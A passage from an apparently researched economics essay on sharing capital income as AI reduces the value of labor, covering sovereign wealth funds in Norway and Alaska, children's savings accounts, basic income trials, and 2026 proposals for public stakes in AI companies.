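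Trammell and Patel answer that redistribution should get easier in some ways. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than pay. They also argue that people can have political leverage even if nobody needs their labor, because they could do great damage. They compare political power to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and now have to get at the gym.

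The gym comparison is weak on the point that matters most, because Trammell and Patel don't say what institution would turn a capacity for harm into a say over tax law. A commenter on their essay also objects that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A government that feared these weapons would also have a reason to watch its population closely, or to want a smaller one.

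Their other argument, that voters can redistribute as long as democracy lasts, is stronger, and it makes timing important. In California, 48% voted for a wealth tax when almost everyone there still depended on work and opponents outspent supporters ten to one. People who want such taxes have reason to pass them before labor loses its value, and to make them hard to repeal. Owners have the same reason to act early, and Proposition 42 is already law.

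## Evidence on public ownership and capital for everyone

A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would last longer because selling shares the government already holds would meet more political and legal resistance. Public ownership may also bring in more money, because companies work hard to shrink their tax bills but not their payments to shareholders. A government that owns a tenth of a company may therefore collect more than one that takes a tenth of its profits in tax.

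### What a child would own

A government can share out the income from capital in several ways. It can own assets collectively through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run investment fund. It can put assets into an account in each person's name. Or it can leave ownership as it is and pay everyone a cash income from taxes.

As in the five-family example, an equal payment narrows gaps but leaves families in the same order, whether the money comes from taxes or from a fund.

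Ownership matters more when a family loses what it has. If a man put his whole fortune of $500,000 into a business that failed, in an economy without wages, his children would have nothing to live on and nothing to save. If each child also had a claim on a public fund that nobody could sell or borrow against, the father couldn't lose it for them. A tax-funded income would reach the children too, but only as long as voters kept paying for it and raised it as the economy grew. In an economy growing 10% a year, a fixed payment loses 85% of its value relative to average income in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues note that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby to keep the payment fixed. The income from a stake in capital grows with the capital.

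They add that people must not be able to transfer their stakes or accumulate other people's, or the effect on inequality would largely disappear. In 1992, for example, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs for very little. A small group soon controlled the most valuable companies, although rigged auctions later in the decade were also a major cause.

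But people can't use a stake they can't sell to buy a house or start a business, so it does more to protect them from becoming poorer than to help them move up.

### How much a fund could pay

The dividend from a public fund, as a share of national income, is

fund's share of all capital × capital's share of income × fraction of the return paid out

If a fund owns 20% of all capital, capital gets 60% of income, and the fund pays out half its return, citizens receive 6% of national income in equal parts. With an average income of $80,000 per person, that is $4,800 each, or $19,200 for a family of four. Other combinations, still with a capital share of 60%, give:

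| Fund's share of capital | A quarter paid out | Half paid out | All paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

A high payout shrinks the fund's share of capital over time. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and private owners spend a fifth of what they earn, so their wealth grows 8% a year. A fund that pays out half its return grows 5% a year. If citizens spend their dividends, the fund's share of capital falls from 20% to about 10% in 30 years, and the dividend falls from 6% of national income to 2.9%. If the fund paid out a fifth of its return instead, it would keep its 20% share, but the dividend would be 2.4% of national income from the start.

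The effect on mobility is smaller than the effect on living standards. In the earlier example, with a capital share of 0.6 and wealth persistence of 0.8, total income had a persistence of 0.76. A fund that owned 20% of capital and paid out its whole return would lower this to 0.73, and one that owned half would lower it to 0.67, because less of the difference between families would come from private wealth. If all income came from capital, even the larger fund would leave persistence at 0.8. That fund would halve the income gaps between families, but the remaining gaps would all come from wealth that parents can pass on.

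### Norway and Alaska

Norway invests its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026) puts the fund's value at 22,683 billion kroner in June 2026, about 4 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Its *Key figures* page gives an average return of 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, after inflation and costs. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly 120,000 kroner per person, so the fund would keep growing at past returns.

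Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, list Norway, with its oil fund, among their models for giving everyone capital. But no Norwegian has an account in the fund or gets a check from it. Its money helps pay for schools, hospitals and pensions through the state budget. A Norwegian child therefore benefits from the fund whatever her parents earned or lost, but she can't invest her share of it or leave it to anyone. Norway's high mobility isn't good evidence for such funds, because the country also has a large welfare state, and mobility in its oil regions rose before the fund was large.

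Alaska also has an oil fund, but it pays residents in cash. According to Fortune (2025), the fund was worth $83 billion in 2025, and Alaskans used the dividend for anything from household bills to winter vacations. More than 600,000 people received $1,000 each that year (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025), which adds up to less than 1% of the fund.

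The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how the dividend affected work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before payments began in 1982. The dividend did not change the share of Alaskans with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people worked less, while spending by everyone else created jobs. The study provides little evidence about mobility, which would depend on what families did with the money. If a family invested a child's $1,000 every year at 5%, the child would have about $28,000 at 18, while a family that needed the money for heating would have none of it left to pass on.

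Alaska's fund has survived for decades, but politicians have taken a growing share of the payout. Since 2017 the legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor proposed about $3,900 in 2025 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever when adjusted for inflation. In 2026 they kept it at $1,000 and added $200 only because war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, Sabbatini reports in the *Juneau Independent*.

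The rest of the money pays for public services, so Alaskans don't lose it entirely. But Alaska has no state income tax, so the cut took the same $2,900 from an oil executive's child as from a cleaner's child.

### States that live on rents

Laine worries that a government that doesn't need workers has little reason to look after them. Oil states are the closest existing test, because their governments rely on income from a resource rather than on taxes on work.

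In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-producing states were about 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic governments, and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. But in a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no sign that oil income had made them less democratic. Countries that are autocratic for other reasons may be more likely to depend on oil.

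Ordinary people fare very differently across countries rich in oil and gas. Kuwait and Qatar give citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, and don't tax their wages. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Norway was already a stable democracy with broad taxes when it found oil. These cases suggest that AI income would mostly strengthen whatever political system a country already had, though four cases are too few to establish this.

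The Gulf states also show that generous sharing can create a hereditary class. Most people living in Qatar are foreign workers who, like their children, have almost no chance of becoming citizens. A Qatari's claim on the oil income comes from having a Qatari father. If every country shared its AI income only with citizens, citizenship might be the most valuable thing most people inherited.

### Accounts for children

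Accounts in each child's name come closer to what rich parents do for their children. The best experiment is SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK). In 2007, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis randomly selected about 2,700 newborns from Oklahoma's birth records and gave a random half of them a college savings account with $1,000 in it.

When the children were about four, mothers whose children had accounts reported slightly better social and emotional development in those children, and the gains were larger in poorer families. These mothers also had fewer symptoms of depression and were more likely to keep their hopes for the child's education. Since $1,000 buys little education, the account probably worked mostly by changing what parents expected. The children only turned 18 in 2025, so it is too early to know whether they will be richer as adults. Hopes about college would also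 help less if degrees stopped leading to better pay.

"Baby bonds" are bigger accounts aimed at poorer children. Connecticut invests $3,200 for every child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. They can spend the money on education, a home, a business or retirement between the ages of 18 and 30, and the oldest turn 18 in 2041. Senator Cory Booker's national proposal would deposit up to $2,000 a year for each of the poorest children, or more than $30,000 by adulthood before any returns. Berggruen and Gardels note that California already gives low-income first graders up to $1,500 for college.

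The largest scheme so far is the federal Trump Accounts program, which launched on July 4, 2026. Children born from 2025 through 2028 can get $1,000 from the government, and families can add up to $5,000 a year for any child. The money can't be withdrawn until the child is 18. *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the Treasury opened more than 60 million accounts automatically, but that a parent has to claim the account before the $1,000 arrives. By early December only 1.7 million children had received it, about a quarter of those eligible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* estimate cited in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

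In SEED OK, by contrast, parents didn't have to do anything to get the deposit. Poor families are often slower to claim benefits that need an application. If that happens with the federal money, they will gain the least from the accounts even though they need them most.

By October the accounts held about $4.5 billion, or $64 per child, and more than half of it came from charitable gifts. The largest pledge, from the technology billionaires Michael and Susan Dell, gives $250 to children of 10 and under in areas that aren't rich. The total had passed $9 billion by December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), but that is still only about $130 per child.

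The accounts could easily widen gaps between families. At a 7% return, a child with only the government's $1,000 would have about $3,400 at 18. A child whose parents also put in $5,000 a year would have about $173,000, or 51 times as much. Many of those parents would have saved the money anyway, so the accounts may not cause much of that gap. But a scheme with a flat deposit and a tax break for extra saving does little to help children of non-owners catch up.

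The government's calculator projects that the $1,000 alone would grow to $243,000 by age 55. The projection assumes that shares earn more than 10% a year for 55 years and is not adjusted for inflation.

### Trials of guaranteed income

Researchers have tested cash more thoroughly than assets. In the largest American trial, led by Eva Vivalt, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. More important for mobility, they saved more but also borrowed more, so the effect on their net worth was close to zero.

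Another trial, Baby's First Years, gave 1,000 poor mothers either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. After four years, the children whose mothers got the larger sum did no better on tests of language, behavior and thinking skills. This is consistent with the Swedish lotteries, where windfalls did not improve children's grades.

The cash was still useful, since people spent it on food, rent and helping relatives, which is what a basic income is for. Growiec and colleagues review trials in several countries, including Germany and Finland, and find that basic incomes generally improve well-being and have limited effects on work. But the trials paid a small number of people for a few years, and everyone in them could still look for a job. No country has yet made a basic income permanent. Recipients might save much more if they expected payments for life and shares earned far more than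 they do now.

Cost is also an obstacle to universal cash payments. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. They also cite a survey that asked Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all the work. In that survey, 39% chose a public jobs program and 31% chose monthly cash, so cash might not be the most popular choice even then.

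### Universal basic capital and its rivals

Berggruen and Gardels call universal basic capital "pre-distribution" because it changes who owns assets, whereas a basic income takes money from owners after they have earned it.

Berggruen and Gardels also like Australia's system, in which employers must pay part of each worker's wages into a retirement fund. These funds hold nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But the contributions would stop if wages did. Berggruen and Gardels accept that a universal scheme needs public money to start, since half of Americans have less than $500 in savings. One source they suggest is a tax on companies that profit from personal data. A 1% version designed for California would have raised $434 million a year based on 2021 figures, or about $11 per Californian.

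Growiec and colleagues compare basic capital with other policies in the model described earlier, where output needs both physical capital and thinking. Their ranking is almost the same whether AI automates some essential work or all of it:

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, or sale of permits to build robots and compute, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
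| Tax on land, energy or spending, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower, but by less or less reliably |
| Tax on AI software, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged in the long run |

With partial automation, basic capital might also hold down capital's share of income, by changing how much people save and invest.

The ranking shows only the direction of each effect, not its size. In the ownership column, a basic capital scheme covering 1% of all shares would rank above a 50% capital tax, but it would do far less for a family without wages. The model also doesn't track parents and children, so it can't show whether anyone changes economic rank. Equal stakes that nobody can sell would let every child start with the same income from those stakes, but heirs would still inherit private fortunes as well.

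### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026, proposals for the public to own part of the AI industry came from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and would require firms with other large businesses to split off their AI operations. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

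Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. But young, fast-growing companies rarely pay a 5% dividend, and many AI companies still lose money. The fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments, which would shrink its stake. American households own more than $150 trillion, so even this fund would hold less than 5% of the country's wealth, which places it in the first row of the earlier table.

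OpenAI has made a smaller offer, to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund," and has discussed it with the White House for more than a year, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading AI firm to give 5%. At Sanders's valuation, 5% of the industry would be worth about $700 billion and pay each American about $100 a year.

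President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, though Anthropic was staying out of the plan (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans supported the 50% transfer (Fortune, 2026). Even so, Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass soon, according to WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026).

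### What a stake would cost

Norway and Alaska didn't have to buy the oil behind their sovereign funds because the state already owned it, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the AI industry is too different from the industries behind existing sovereign funds for the comparison to work.

If the government borrows to buy shares, it makes money only if they earn more than it pays in interest. Buying a fifth of American wealth would cost around $30 trillion and roughly double the federal debt. Taking shares as a tax avoids the borrowing, but investors may then expect another such tax and invest less. Dynan and colleagues add that taxing only AI companies requires deciding what counts as one, which will get harder as AI spreads to every company. Waiting until the companies list on the stock market is simpler, but by then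 much of the gain will have gone to private investors. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with small purchases, or passing a law that triggers them automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level.

Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by the economist Mark Garman for all large firms to hand over part of their market value to a fund whose "supershares" everyone would hold equally. Including all large firms would spread the cost more widely and remove the need to define an AI company.

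A company that donates shares to the government may expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder partly to protect them from regulation and losses.

### Who would control the companies

When a government owns part of a company it also regulates, a strict safety rule could lower the value of every citizen's stake. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict over OpenAI's plan. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider economy. A fund that never voted would avoid that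 influence, but Dynan and colleagues expect that people who want such a fund would worry about the restriction eroding over time.

Norway reduces the problem by dividing control between the finance ministry, which sets the strategy, and the central bank, which invests the money. The fund also invests only abroad, so Norwegian politicians can't use it to favor companies at home. An American fund for AI shares would lack that second safeguard, because most of the companies are American.

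Delilah Rothenberg, in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, objects that central funds leave most people dependent on modest payouts, with no say in how companies behave. Rothenberg would have operators of self-driving taxis pay a share of fares, 15% in one version, into a trust run by displaced drivers. Drivers would get income, shares in the platform and investment accounts. This would give them more power than a national dividend, but they would qualify only because they once had the job. Someone who grew up after taxis became self-driving would need a parent in the trust to benefit, so the stake would be hereditary too.

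### Countries with no AI companies to own

Sanders's dividend would go to people in America, though the companies earn money worldwide. Foreign ownership makes a country look more equal in Growiec and colleagues' model, as it does in Wossnig's simulation, but it also makes the country poorer.

The government of a country without AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does. Shares in companies around the world made up 72.1% of Norway's fund in June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Garman's scheme bases companies' contributions on their domestic sales, so a country that imports AI could also charge foreign AI companies for access to its market, if it had enough customers that the companies wouldn't leave.

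Poorer countries have less money to invest and less bargaining power. Suppose a country with an income of $5,000 per person invests 1% of that income in shares every year and earns a 7% return. After 20 years it would own about $2,050 of shares per person, enough to pay each person roughly $80 a year. Norway's fund already holds around 200 times as much per person.
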